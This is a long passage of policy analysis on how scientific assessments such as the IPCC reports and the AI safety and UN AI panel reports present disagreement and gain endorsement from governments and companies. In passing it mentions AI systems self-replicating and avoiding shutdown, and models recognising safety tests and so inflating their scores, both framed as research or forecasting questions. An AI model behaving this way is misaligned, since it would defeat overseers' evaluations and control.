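In climate assessments, the lowest likelihood term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 1% down to zero. This is a bigger problem for AI than for climate, because the difference between one chance in a hundred and one in a million may matter little for a local flood but matters a great deal for human extinction. The people who disagree most about AI also often differ within that range or just above it. An AI assessment would need more steps at the bottom of the scale, or plain numbers.

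### The sea-level range of 2007

In its 2007 report, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, compared with the end of the twentieth century. Its 2001 report had given 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100. A reader comparing the two could easily conclude that scientists had become less worried about the worst case.

The projection assumed that ice would keep flowing from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea at the rates observed between 1993 and 2003. Glaciers in both places had recently sped up, but no published model could predict how much further this would go, so the range excluded any faster flow. The report explained this in the text and added that if the flow increased in line with temperature, the top of the range would rise by 10 to 20 centimetres. It said that larger values were possible, but that the process was too poorly understood to give an upper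 bound.

Each step was defensible, and the caveat appeared near the table. But newspapers and planners mostly used the numbers, and a range that omits an unknown quantity looks the same as one that includes it. Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Michael Oppenheimer (2012) interviewed people involved and found that new observations had undermined an earlier consensus about the West Antarctic ice sheet. The way the IPCC had chosen and grouped its authors made it harder for them to reach a new consensus, and the headline range did not include a number for the ice because they could not agree on one.

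The IPCC's 2021 report handled the same problem better. It gave a likely sea-level rise of 28 to 101 centimetres by 2100 across its emissions scenarios, based on the processes that scientists could model. It stated separately, with low confidence, that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out under very high emissions, because of processes that scientists were unable to model.

Brysse, Oreskes, O'Reilly and Oppenheimer (2013) argue that the 2007 range fits a wider pattern. In *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* they compared past projections with what happened and concluded that scientists had tended to understate several effects of warming, including sea-level rise and the loss of Arctic sea ice. They attribute this to professional norms of restraint and scepticism, under which scientists risk more embarrassment by predicting something dramatic than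 by predicting too little.

This is plausible, although Brysse and her co-authors examined selected cases, so they cannot show how often scientists understate overall. Climate models have predicted average temperatures fairly well, and the IPCC's mistake about Himalayan glaciers overstated the danger. The ozone models, however, had underestimated the winter losses that the Ozone Trends Panel found. Ressa's remark that the UN AI panel's report shows the "floor" of its members' concern describes a similar tendency to understate. This tendency could become stronger when companies take part, because they have much more reason to challenge overstatements than to correct understatements.

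### Having outsiders rework the disputed data

When experts disagree about a particular study, authors can do better than describe the disagreement. The best example is the Health Effects Institute in Boston. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the makers of cars and engines founded it in 1980 because neither side trusted research that the other had paid for, and each provided half of the institute's core budget. One committee of scientists selects the research, and a different committee reviews the results and publishes its commentary alongside them. The funders have no say in either step.

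Two studies linked fine particles, the smallest kind of soot and dust, to early death. Harvard researchers followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. They reported in 1993 that, after adjusting for smoking and other differences between people, death rates were 26% higher in the dirtiest city, Steubenville, Ohio, than in the cleanest, Portage, Wisconsin. In 1995 a second team used American Cancer Society records on about 550,000 people and found that death rates were 17% higher in the most polluted areas than in the least polluted. The EPA relied heavily on both studies when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997.

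Industry groups objected that the link might reflect poverty, climate or poor medical care, and demanded the raw data. Harvard had promised its participants confidentiality and would not release their records to the companies. Instead, Harvard and the cancer society gave the Health Effects Institute access. An expert panel held a competition and picked a team that had taken no part in the original work, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

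Krewski's team first audited the data by comparing samples of the computer files with the original questionnaires and death certificates, then repeated the published calculations. It found a few errors, none of which mattered much. Its own figures were 28% for the six cities and 18% for the cancer society data. The team then tried to make the link disappear by trying other statistical models and adding factors that critics had raised, such as local income, climate and access to health care.

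The institute published the results in July 2000. The team had upheld the link between particles and death "without substantively altering the original findings". But it also found that the risk was greater among people with less education, for reasons nobody could fully explain. Sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, was also linked to deaths, and the estimated effect of particles shrank when the team took it into account. The results broadly supported the original researchers' conclusion about the danger, but also their critics' view that the picture was less simple than the headline figures implied.

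The reanalysis settled the narrow question it addressed, but opponents of the limits continued to fight them on other grounds. The American Trucking Associations and others continued a lawsuit against the limits and lost in the Supreme Court in 2001, on the legal question of whether the EPA had to consider costs. An appeals court upheld the limits the next year. Critics of the science shifted from questioning Harvard's calculations to questioning whether the government should use data that the public could not see. In 2018 the EPA, under new leadership, proposed to restrict its use of such studies, with support from the American Chemistry Council and others. It adopted a version of the rule in January 2021, and a federal judge struck it down within weeks.

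The vehicle makers kept paying for the institute, which went on to fund much larger studies, including one of about 68 million older Americans. These studies linked air pollution to deaths even where the air met the existing limits. The EPA tightened its annual limit in 2024, then asked a court in November 2025 to strike the new limit down, arguing that the previous administration had cut corners in its review. This puts the institute in an awkward position, because one of its founding funders now opposes a rule that rests partly on research the institute supported. Equal funding can stop either side from buying the result, but one side may still lose interest in using it.

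Some AI disputes would suit this treatment. If a developer and a government institute disagreed about how much models' awareness of being tested had inflated a safety score, an outside team paid equally by both could rerun the tests and try other explanations. METR's work on OpenAI's transcripts was similar, except that OpenAI controlled the terms. But the method needs existing data, so it cannot settle arguments about what much more capable systems might do.

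### An attempt to bring the two sides together

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, tested whether long discussion could settle such an argument. In April 2023 it recruited 22 people for an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what evidence would change their minds. Eleven were sceptics, mostly "superforecasters", who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. The other eleven were experts concerned about AI. The institute published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

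Over eight weeks, sceptics and concerned participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. They read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
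|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even this small change had little to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after GPT-4's release.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups also disagreed little about anything they could check soon. The participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether evaluators at METR, then called ARC Evals, would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that, for a typical pair of opponents 22.7 percentage points apart, learning the answer would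 narrow the gap by only about 1.2 points on average.

The two groups differed more deeply about how the world works. Sceptics assumed that big changes usually take a long time and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from what had happened to other large animals when humans arrived. The groups also disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed human abilities, whether it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

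The two groups were much closer on a broader question, the probability of severe harm over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing and about extinction in particular. An assessment that asked only about extinction by 2100 would have overstated how far apart the groups were.

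This was a small study of people chosen because they disagreed. Coefficient Giving, which paid for it, also helped to find the concerned participants. But the lack of change in people's beliefs is not unique to AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations in various fields. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. Many thought they had learned when each side's theory held, which is useful for an assessment to report even if nobody changes sides.

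*Why They Disagree* (2025) mapped arguments that prominent optimists and pessimists about AI had made on a podcast. It similarly concluded that they differed mainly in their forecasts, their beliefs about cause and effect, and their ideas of intelligence and control, and less in their moral values. If so, assessors can describe most of the disagreement without judging anyone's ethics.

### What newer forecasts add

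One way to choose between the two camps is to compare how well they have predicted so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* did this for an earlier tournament, held in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in time. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, compared with 24.6% for experts.

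But over all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, the more worried group was about as accurate as the other. People's accuracy had almost no relationship to how much long-term risk they saw, so assessors cannot yet use short-term records to decide whose view of 2100 deserves more weight. Combining forecasts did help, since the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it was no more accurate than extending existing trends.

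Weighting experts' views by their knowledge is also difficult. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that those least familiar with AI safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. The research may persuade people, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read it. In either case, a panel that required familiarity with this research would probably produce higher risk estimates, and a company that disliked the estimates would point out that the requirement had raised them.

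A more promising approach is to ask for estimates under stated conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked about an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best people at mental and physical tasks. Readers who disagree about the speed of progress can still use the same estimates.

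Agreement also depends on the size of the harm. Experts and superforecasters gave similar median probabilities, 62% and 70%, that AI would cause a smaller disaster by 2050, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The public's median was 35%. A company and a regulator that can't agree on the probability of extinction might well agree to prepare for an accident of that size.

### How the AI reports handle disagreement

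The UN AI panel has a mandate to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus. Its July 2026 report carries a disclaimer that it represents a broad consensus and that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Such a disclaimer is almost unavoidable with 40 authors, but readers cannot tell from it which points some members would reject, and no member used the option to print a dissent.

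Tucker and colleagues accuse the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI of understating its disagreements. They ask it to present competing views, explain the basis for each, and use calibrated confidence language. The criticism is fair for only some chapters. On the economy, for example, the panel does set out competing forecasts, which differ by a factor of ten or more. The most cautious estimate is that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over a decade. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. The panel explains that the forecasts depend on assumptions about how fast firms adopt AI and whether new kinds of work appear. It also cites a large survey in which most of the disagreement was about how labour markets would absorb AI, rather than how quickly AI would advance.

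The panel treats loss of control very differently. It writes that the risk "grows significantly" as AI systems gain more freedom to act, but does not mention that some experts find the severe scenarios implausible. In the 2026 International AI Safety Report, published five months earlier, Bengio and colleagues write that some experts consider such scenarios implausible while others think extinction is possible, and that the two sides disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how those systems will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. The panel may have meant a milder loss of control, on which its members did agree. But a sceptical company could quote one report against the other, even though Bengio helped to lead both.

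Agreed wording is also not necessarily neutral, because it can hide a choice that nobody debated in public. Eryk Salvaggio makes this objection in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026). In 2019 the OECD defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives". The 40-member UN panel describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and doesn't mention the people who set the goals. Salvaggio thinks this will steer policy away from developers' responsibility. That probably overstates the influence of one definition, especially since, as he acknowledges, the panel's report attributes much of the harm to design and deployment decisions.

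The International AI Safety Report's section on loss of control describes both camps but does not indicate how large they are or give any probabilities. Its chapter on future capabilities does give numbers. In one pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would soon speed up so much that six years' worth would take two. The median AI forecasting expert put it at 20% and the median superforecaster at 8%. Printing both figures is better than averaging them. The report then says that forecasters' estimates "increased to 18%" if AI could outperform people on month-long research projects, but it does not specify which group this means, and the experts' median was already 20%.

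The report also presents four OECD scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It describes all four as plausible and gives no probabilities. The list suits a government that wants to test its plans against each scenario, but is less useful to one that can prepare for only two.

An advantage of numerical forecasts is that events can prove them wrong. Bengio and colleagues printed a forecast that AI had an even chance of scoring 55% by 2027, and 75% by 2030, on the easier problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test. By July 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was reporting a top score of 88%. The two reports may not refer to exactly the same set of problems, but the forecast was clearly too cautious. If it had said only that "substantial progress is expected", the result would not have revealed the error. Future editions could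 print the old forecasts beside the results, so that readers can see how far to trust the new ones. The UN panel could start with its first annual report, which it expects to inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027.

### Ten estimates and three findings

Suppose ten experts estimate the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and their answers are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 3, 10, 20, 25 and 30%. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, is 2%. The mean is about 9%.

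A consensus sentence might read, "Experts judge such a catastrophe very unlikely, with a median estimate of 2%." This is accurate, and a developer would probably be happy to endorse it, but it leaves out the three experts who put the chance at 20% or more. Reporting the mean instead would make the risk sound more than four times as large, yet both figures count as "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale. Writers following the IPCC's guidance would hesitate to give any probability here, because agreement is so low.

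They could instead write, "Expert estimates range from 0.1% to 30%." No expert could complain of being left out, but the range hides how the estimates cluster. Five of the ten experts put the risk at 1% or below, four put it at 10% or above, and one is in between. A reader may assume that the truth is probably around 15%, which no expert believes, and each side can quote the end of the range it prefers.

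A range like this could also be mistaken for a statement of ignorance. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates ignorance with a die that has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. CSET proposes reporting both figures, as "belief" and "plausibility", when the main problem is lack of knowledge. One expert could give such a pair, whereas a range drawn from ten experts' single estimates shows how far they disagree. Report writers should make clear which kind of range they are giving.

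The third version describes the groups: "Five of ten experts put the chance at 1% or less, mainly because they expect society to respond in time. Four put it at 10% or more, mainly because they expect AI to exceed human abilities before anyone can control it reliably. One gave 3%." This is the most informative of the three, and both a developer and a regulator could accept it as fair. But it makes the two camps look evenly matched, when the split may only reflect who accepted the invitation. It also hides differences within the camps, such as the tenfold range among the five lower estimates.

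The choice of authors also affects the numbers. If the expert at 30% had declined to take part, the median would have fallen to 1% and the mean to 6.7%. If one of the experts at 0.1% had declined instead, the median would have risen to 3% and the mean to 10%. With so few experts, a median of "2%" is much less precise than it looks.

Neither average is right for every purpose. The mean suits a government calculating expected losses, provided it trusts all ten experts equally, because a 30% chance of disaster adds far more to expected losses than a 0.1% chance. But the four highest answers make up about 95% of the total, so one expert can change the mean a lot. If the expert who answered 30% had answered 60%, the mean would have risen to 12% and the median would not have changed. The median protects against exaggeration, but it ignores how high the highest estimates are.

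The best finding would probably use the third wording and include all ten numbers, along with what each group thinks would change its mind. If the authors also want a headline figure, they should choose between the mean and the median before collecting any estimates, because after that everyone will know which one favors their view.

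## Approval and endorsement by governments and companies

An assessment is shared only if a developer and a regulator who both consider its findings fair also say so publicly. Such a statement is an endorsement, and officials choose its verb carefully because it determines what they can later deny having agreed to.

### From taking note to approving every line

| Form | What the endorser commits to | What it can still deny |
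|---|---|---|
| Taking note | Acknowledging that the report exists | Every finding, and that the report is any good |
| Welcoming | Approving of the work in general | Any particular finding |
| Signing as an individual | The person's own agreement with the text | That the person's employer agrees |
| Signing for an institution | The text, even after the person who signed has left | Anything the text leaves vague |
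| Approving line by line | Each sentence, after a chance to object to it | The longer report behind the summary, and any duty to act |

Disagreement over whether to "welcome" a report or only "note" it can hold up a conference. In December 2018, two months after the IPCC finished its report on 1.5°C of warming, most countries at the UN climate talks in Poland wanted to "welcome" it. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would only "note" it. Jim Skea, who chairs the IPCC, reproduces the compromise in *Aspiring to consensus* (2025). Governments welcomed the report's "timely completion" and thanked the scientists for work "reflecting the best available science", but this passage did not repeat any of the findings.

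Personal signatures are harder to rank. A scientist who signs a report may endorse all of it, which is more than a government does by welcoming it, but the signature does not commit the scientist's employer. The letter from DuPont's chairman to the senators committed the company, but McFarland's work on the Ozone Trends Panel did not.

### How the IPCC approves a summary

The IPCC has separate words for its own levels of endorsement. Governments "accept" the long chapters as a whole, meaning that they find them comprehensive, objective and balanced. They "approve" the much shorter summary for policymakers line by line. The rules, in IPCC (2013), lead up to this in stages:

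1. The authors draft the chapters, and outside experts normally have eight weeks to comment.
2. The authors revise the chapters and send them to governments as well as experts, along with a draft of the summary. This round lasts at least eight weeks, and each government sends one combined set of comments.
3. The scientists who chair the working group prepare a final draft of the summary, and governments comment on it in writing once more.
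4. Government delegates meet, usually for about a week, and go through the summary line by line with chapter authors present. Small "contact groups" work on the passages that cause trouble.
5. The delegates approve the summary and accept the chapters. The authors list any changes the chapters need in order to match the summary.
6. The full panel formally accepts the report. It can note disagreements but cannot change the summary.

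Late changes to a chapter of the IPCC's 1995 report set off a public dispute, which is one reason to list such changes. The IPCC also publishes the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies once a report is final.

The authors have no veto at the meeting. The rules state only that the lead authors "should be consulted", although IPCC (2024) says that their participation ensures that any changes are consistent with the chapters and scientifically sound. Their influence comes from the requirement that the summary match the chapters, which makes it awkward for delegates to insist on a sentence after its author has said that the evidence does not support it.

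This happened at a meeting in Berlin in April 2014, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014). The United States wanted the summary to say that gases other than carbon dioxide made up about 25% of cumulative emissions since 1970. An author replied that researchers had not worked out cumulative totals for those gases to the same degree, so the sentence would not reflect the literature. The delegates settled for saying that these gases had made up about 25% of emissions each year.

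Authors can therefore usually keep unsupported sentences out of the summary, but they cannot prevent the removal of a supported but inconvenient finding, because the summary would still be consistent with the chapters without it.

### The figures that governments cut in 2014

The Berlin meeting was about the IPCC's report on ways to limit emissions. The authors had sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups and plotted how each group's emissions had changed. The draft showed that much of the recent growth in emissions came from expanding developing economies, especially China. The authors explained that income was the most important determinant of emissions of the indicators they had assessed.

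Several developing countries objected that grouping countries by income at one point in time gave biased results and ignored history, and that a World Bank classification was not relevant to climate change. They also knew that negotiators would use the summary in talks on a new climate agreement. The authors replied that the usual division into developed and developing countries would hide the poorest countries, whose emissions remained low.

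A contact group argued about this for three days. On the last day, the authors offered to keep similar groups but use the word "income" only in a footnote, and several countries rejected that too. On Friday evening Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the meeting's three co-chairs, proposed deleting the figures. Three figures and part of a fourth were removed, including one that grouped countries by region rather than income. Two paragraphs and part of a third were also removed.

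The United States, Norway, France and others then tried to keep two references to the chapters where readers could find the missing material. China, India, Saudi Arabia and others also opposed this, and the delegates deleted the references. Germany's proposal to say that ten countries produced about 70% of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry in 2010 also failed.

The section on international cooperation lost even more. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had led the drafting with a Chinese colleague, describes the cuts in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014). A contact group started on the text at about 11 p.m. on Friday with two hours to finish. It cut almost 75% of the words, sometimes because one or two countries wanted a sentence removed. Several delegates introduced themselves as negotiators in the UN climate talks, so they were approving an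 assessment of research on their own work. Stavins calls this an "irreconcilable conflict of interest". IPCC policy would probably not have let an author with that conflict write the section.

The co-chairs replied in *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2* (2014) that the authors had also agreed to the final text, and that the chapters and the longer technical summary were unchanged. Stavins accepted the second point and urged people to read those documents instead. Some of the deleted emissions figures survived in the technical summary, according to the blog Stochastic Trend (2014). But the approved summary condensed more than 2,000 pages into 33 because few ministers will read that much.

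The countries that objected to the income groups had a reasonable point. Any grouping makes some countries look more responsible than others, and present income leaves out who emitted most in the past. Edenhofer said afterwards, in PIK's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), that the real difficulty was the "entanglements of facts and values". The objection justified adding a second figure showing past emissions, but not leaving readers without either figure.

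The IPCC's principles allow delegates to record disagreement instead. If they cannot reach consensus on a report, they explain the differing views and record them on request (IPCC, 2013). In 2007, Austria and Tuvalu used footnotes to object to statements that stayed in the report. Austria said it could not agree with a statement on nuclear power, and Tuvalu questioned whether saving forests was cheap. In 2014, a footnote naming the countries that rejected income groups might have kept the figures in the report, though some governments would have disliked being named. An AI body that asks governments for approval should, by default, record objections in footnotes rather than remove findings.

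### What approval gains

The main argument for accepting these difficulties is that governments find it hard to disown a text they have approved. According to *Governmental Approval*, a scholarly chapter on the IPCC, people generally expect that nobody will question approved statements in other international forums, particularly the UN climate negotiations. Negotiators can then start from the summary and argue about policy.

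The Berlin summary shows what this can achieve. It states that in scenarios likely to keep warming below 2°C, global emissions in 2050 are 40 to 70% lower than in 2010. Several developing countries wanted these numbers removed because they considered them prescriptive. After long negotiations, the numbers stayed, with more detail added about other scenarios. Every government in the room then approved a figure that implied enormous changes to the world's energy supply, and the countries that had objected could no longer claim that they hadn't been consulted.

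Government comments can also improve a text. Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* reports a study that compared drafts and final versions of eight IPCC summaries from 2007 and 2014. Most became longer and clearer, with more examples, apart from a few large deletions of political material. Some edits did not help. For example, the Berlin draft said that emissions had risen faster from 2000 to 2010 than in each of the previous three decades. After Canada and Saudi Arabia objected, this was changed to say that emissions kept increasing "with larger absolute decadal increases toward the end of this period".

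Governments can still distance themselves from a report they have approved. When the IPCC finished its 1.5°C report in 2018, the United States stated for the record that its approval meant only that the summary was consistent with the full report, not that the country endorsed all the findings. The IPCC's rules describe approval in almost the same words. Saudi Arabia attached a condition to its acceptance, objecting to the report's references to countries' climate pledges. A new assessment body could close the gap between approval and endorsement by defining approval as agreement that a sentence is a fair account of the evidence.

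Approval has also become harder to get. Skea reported that by May 2025, three plenary sessions had failed to agree on a timetable for the IPCC's next set of reports, and governments had been unable to agree on the record of their previous meeting. An AI assessment could not come out every year with delays like that.

Governments could instead approve a one- or two-page list of findings, leaving the rest of the report to its authors. The Berlin meeting got through 33 pages in six days, so a list that short might take a day or two, even if every line were contentious. This would give governments some of the involvement that developing countries wanted when they negotiated the UN AI panel. The authors would have to choose the findings themselves, because governments would otherwise leave out the awkward ones.

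### Governments and the AI reports

None of the three AI bodies asks governments to approve its findings. The International AI Safety Report does not represent the views of the governments that supported it, and Bengio and colleagues add that government-nominated advisers gave "technical feedback only". The closest thing to a government endorsement is two forewords by ministers. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, calls the report an essential tool for policymakers. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, goes a little further, writing that the world's frameworks for managing AI risk are immature and have significant gaps in evidence. On the scale above, both forewords count as welcoming the report, but neither commits a government to any of its findings on specific risks.

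In February 2026 Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back the second edition, even though it had backed the first and its officials had commented on earlier drafts of the second. The United States is also not on the report's list of countries and organisations that nominated advisers.

The American government gave no public reason, and the Commerce Department, whose name had appeared on the first edition, did not answer a journalist's questions. The government's general policy had changed by then. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* recalls that in February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. That June the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute. The United States also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health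 Organization in January 2026. A general withdrawal from international commitments therefore seems a more likely reason than an objection to a particular finding, though nobody outside the government can be sure.

Withholding support had little practical effect, since supporting the report would not have committed the United States to its contents. It matters more as a signal, because most of the leading developers are American and the government best placed to regulate them would not endorse the report even weakly.

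The United States objected when the UN General Assembly appointed the AI panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said that "AI governance is not a matter for the UN to dictate". According to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026), she wanted the UN to concentrate on its core work, such as peace and security, and not to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The panel is not allowed to regulate or recommend policies, but a government that expects the panel's reports to lead to rules could reasonably object from the start.

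China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour, while 72 of the UN's 193 members did not record a vote. The 117 members in favour voted on a list of people before the panel had written anything, so their votes do not endorse its findings.

Governments first responded to the panel's work together at the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the EU stressing the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI, are also building their own groups. In June, 34 countries joined the United States in a statement on AI opportunities, and in July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI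 Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. The panel's members serve for three years, but the Global Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in May 2027, so governments may have just one chance to jointly accept any of the panel's findings there.

The Singapore Consensus does not claim government approval, because all its contributors, including government officials, speak only for themselves. Its summary is less carefully worded and refers to a "high level of expert agreement on research priorities across global companies, countries, and institutions". Readers could easily take this to mean that the companies agreed, when it was some of their employees who agreed.

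### What company endorsement could look like

As of December 2026, none of the three AI bodies has published a procedure by which companies formally accept or reject its findings, and nobody has asked companies to say whether they agree with each finding. Companies have been willing to make promises about their conduct and to meet governments. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies signed commitments on managing severe risks. In June 2026, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others joined the leaders of the G7 countries for a working lunch. The next month, executives from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft joined heads of state on a new UN-backed commission, although Tanner and colleagues report that its priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline.

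After publishing an assessment, the body responsible could send each AI developer a numbered list of the main findings and ask whether the company endorses them, with a deadline of perhaps 60 days. A named officer with authority over the company's models would reply on its behalf, so that the answer would still stand after any one employee left. American law has similarly required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify financial reports personally since 2002.

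Each company would respond to every finding by accepting it, accepting it with a stated exception, rejecting it, or declining to answer. It would have to give reasons for any exception or rejection and, where possible, evidence. The body would publish all the replies side by side and show where a company gave no answer.

Suppose an assessment finds that current models can often tell a safety test from real use, and that this makes published safety results look better than they should. A developer might accept the first finding but object to the second, citing studies in which recognising a test barely changed a model's behaviour. A regulator would then know that the two sides agree that models can often recognise tests but disagree about how this affects the results, which is a much narrower dispute than whether the tests can be trusted.

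Finally, the design would require endorsers to explain any later departure from the assessment. If the developer later presented clean test results as proof of safety without mentioning that its model could recognise tests, it would have to say publicly why its position had changed. New evidence would be an acceptable reason. Similarly, British listed companies must already either follow a code on how their boards operate or explain why they have not. The explanations are sometimes poor, but investors can see which companies have departed from the code.

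The obvious danger is that companies would gain a veto. In Berlin a sentence could disappear because one government disliked it, and a developer whose signature the authors badly wanted would have the same power. Finishing the text before seeking endorsements removes the formal veto, but it does not stop authors from softening a finding in advance in the hope that everyone will sign. Publishing the comments companies make on drafts, together with the authors' replies, would let outsiders see which sentences changed and at whose request. It would also help if the people who collect endorsements had no part in writing the report, and if nobody treated the number of signatures as a measure of its success.

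Legal risk would probably be a bigger obstacle in practice, because future plaintiffs could use a company's written acceptance that its product could cause serious harm as evidence against it. Some developers would reply with so many exceptions that their acceptance meant little, or accept only findings that nobody disputes. Lawmakers could bar courts from treating an acceptance as an admission of fault, but that would take evidence away from people the product had injured. It seems better to try the procedure first and see whether companies answer.

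Companies also need a reason to take part. DuPont's chairman gave his two answers in March 1988 because three senators had written and asked. After each AI assessment, legislators could write to the head of every frontier developer and ask which findings the company accepts. They would need no new institution to do this, and a refusal to reply would be public.

The table shows how far endorsement has gone for each AI body and for two older assessments.

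| Body | What governments did | What companies did | Strongest endorsement of the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Approve each summary line by line and accept the chapters | Some employees write or review, but companies have no vote | Line-by-line approval by governments |
| Ozone Trends Panel | US agencies and two UN bodies sponsored it | One DuPont employee took part, and DuPont's chairman accepted the result by letter | Signature for an institution |
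| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Over 30 countries and organisations nominated advisers, and the United States withheld support | Reviewed drafts | Welcome from two ministers |
| UN AI panel | Appointed the members by 117 votes to 2 | Some employees are members in a personal capacity | Sign-off by individual members |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Singapore hosted it, and officials contributed as individuals | Employees contributed as individuals | Names of individual contributors |

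## Whether shared statements hold

A company or government can endorse a statement sincerely, and the endorsement can still mean little two years later. Three tests show whether it has held: whether the signatory keeps repeating it, even to people who don't want to hear it; whether the signatory acts on it even when that means giving something up; and whether it survives a change of government or a change in the signatory's incentives.

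Passing one of these tests can be weak evidence that a statement holds. Repeating a sentence takes little effort, and a company may act on a finding mainly because it sells the alternative, as DuPont partly did with CFCs. A government or market can also take decades to change enough to test a statement, so the climate record is more informative than the AI one.

### The 1995 finding on human influence

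In November 1995 government delegates met in Madrid to approve the summary of the IPCC's second report on climate science. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait raised objections, and the delegates argued at length over the word "discernible", but they accepted the sentence "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate." The evidence came mainly from chapter 8, led by Benjamin Santer of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Santer and his colleagues compared observed temperature changes across the globe and at different heights with the patterns that models predicted for greenhouse gases and for natural causes.

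After the meeting, the scientists running the working group asked Santer to revise the chapter to answer reviewers' comments and match the layout of the other chapters. He removed a closing summary and several sentences that stressed doubt. *The 1995 IPCC Report* (Edwards and Schneider, 1997) describes the Global Climate Coalition as an energy industry lobby group. In the spring of 1996 the coalition accused the IPCC of "scientific cleansing". Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, made similar accusations in the *Wall Street Journal*. Santer and 40 other scientists replied that the changes were a normal response to review and that the chapter still discussed uncertainties at length.

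The critics attacked the procedure more than the temperature data, and the IPCC had made this easier by changing a chapter after governments had approved the summary, but the finding survived. On 8 July 1996, executives of 98 oil, steel, car, mining and utility companies wrote to President Clinton to warn against "premature agreements". According to the Global Policy Forum, a senior American official at a conference in Geneva about a week later called for a binding international accord on emissions, largely on the basis of the IPCC's report. Ministers at the conference issued a declaration endorsing the report, but oil exporters and others objected, so the conference as a whole only took note of the declaration.

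### What the coalition's own advisers had written

The Global Climate Coalition knew the science well. Climate Investigations Center's *The Global Climate Coalition Denial and Delay* (2019) reports that following the IPCC was the largest item in the coalition's budget, at over $78,000 in 1996. The money paid for summaries of the findings and for company scientists to attend IPCC meetings. Some company representatives registered for those meetings under the names of other business groups, which made one lobby look like several.

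In December 1995 Lenny Bernstein, a scientist at the oil company Mobil, drafted a primer on climate science for the Global Climate Coalition. Climate Files' *1995 Global Climate Coalition Draft Climate Change Science Primer* quotes his statement that the scientific basis of the greenhouse effect, and the potential effect of human emissions on climate, were "well established and cannot be denied". Bernstein also examined the arguments of well-known sceptics, including Richard Lindzen and Patrick Michaels, and found them unconvincing. The coalition cited both men in a bulletin that same month. Members removed the passages on what scientists agreed on and the five pages on the sceptics before the coalition released the primer. The draft became public only through a lawsuit over car emissions.

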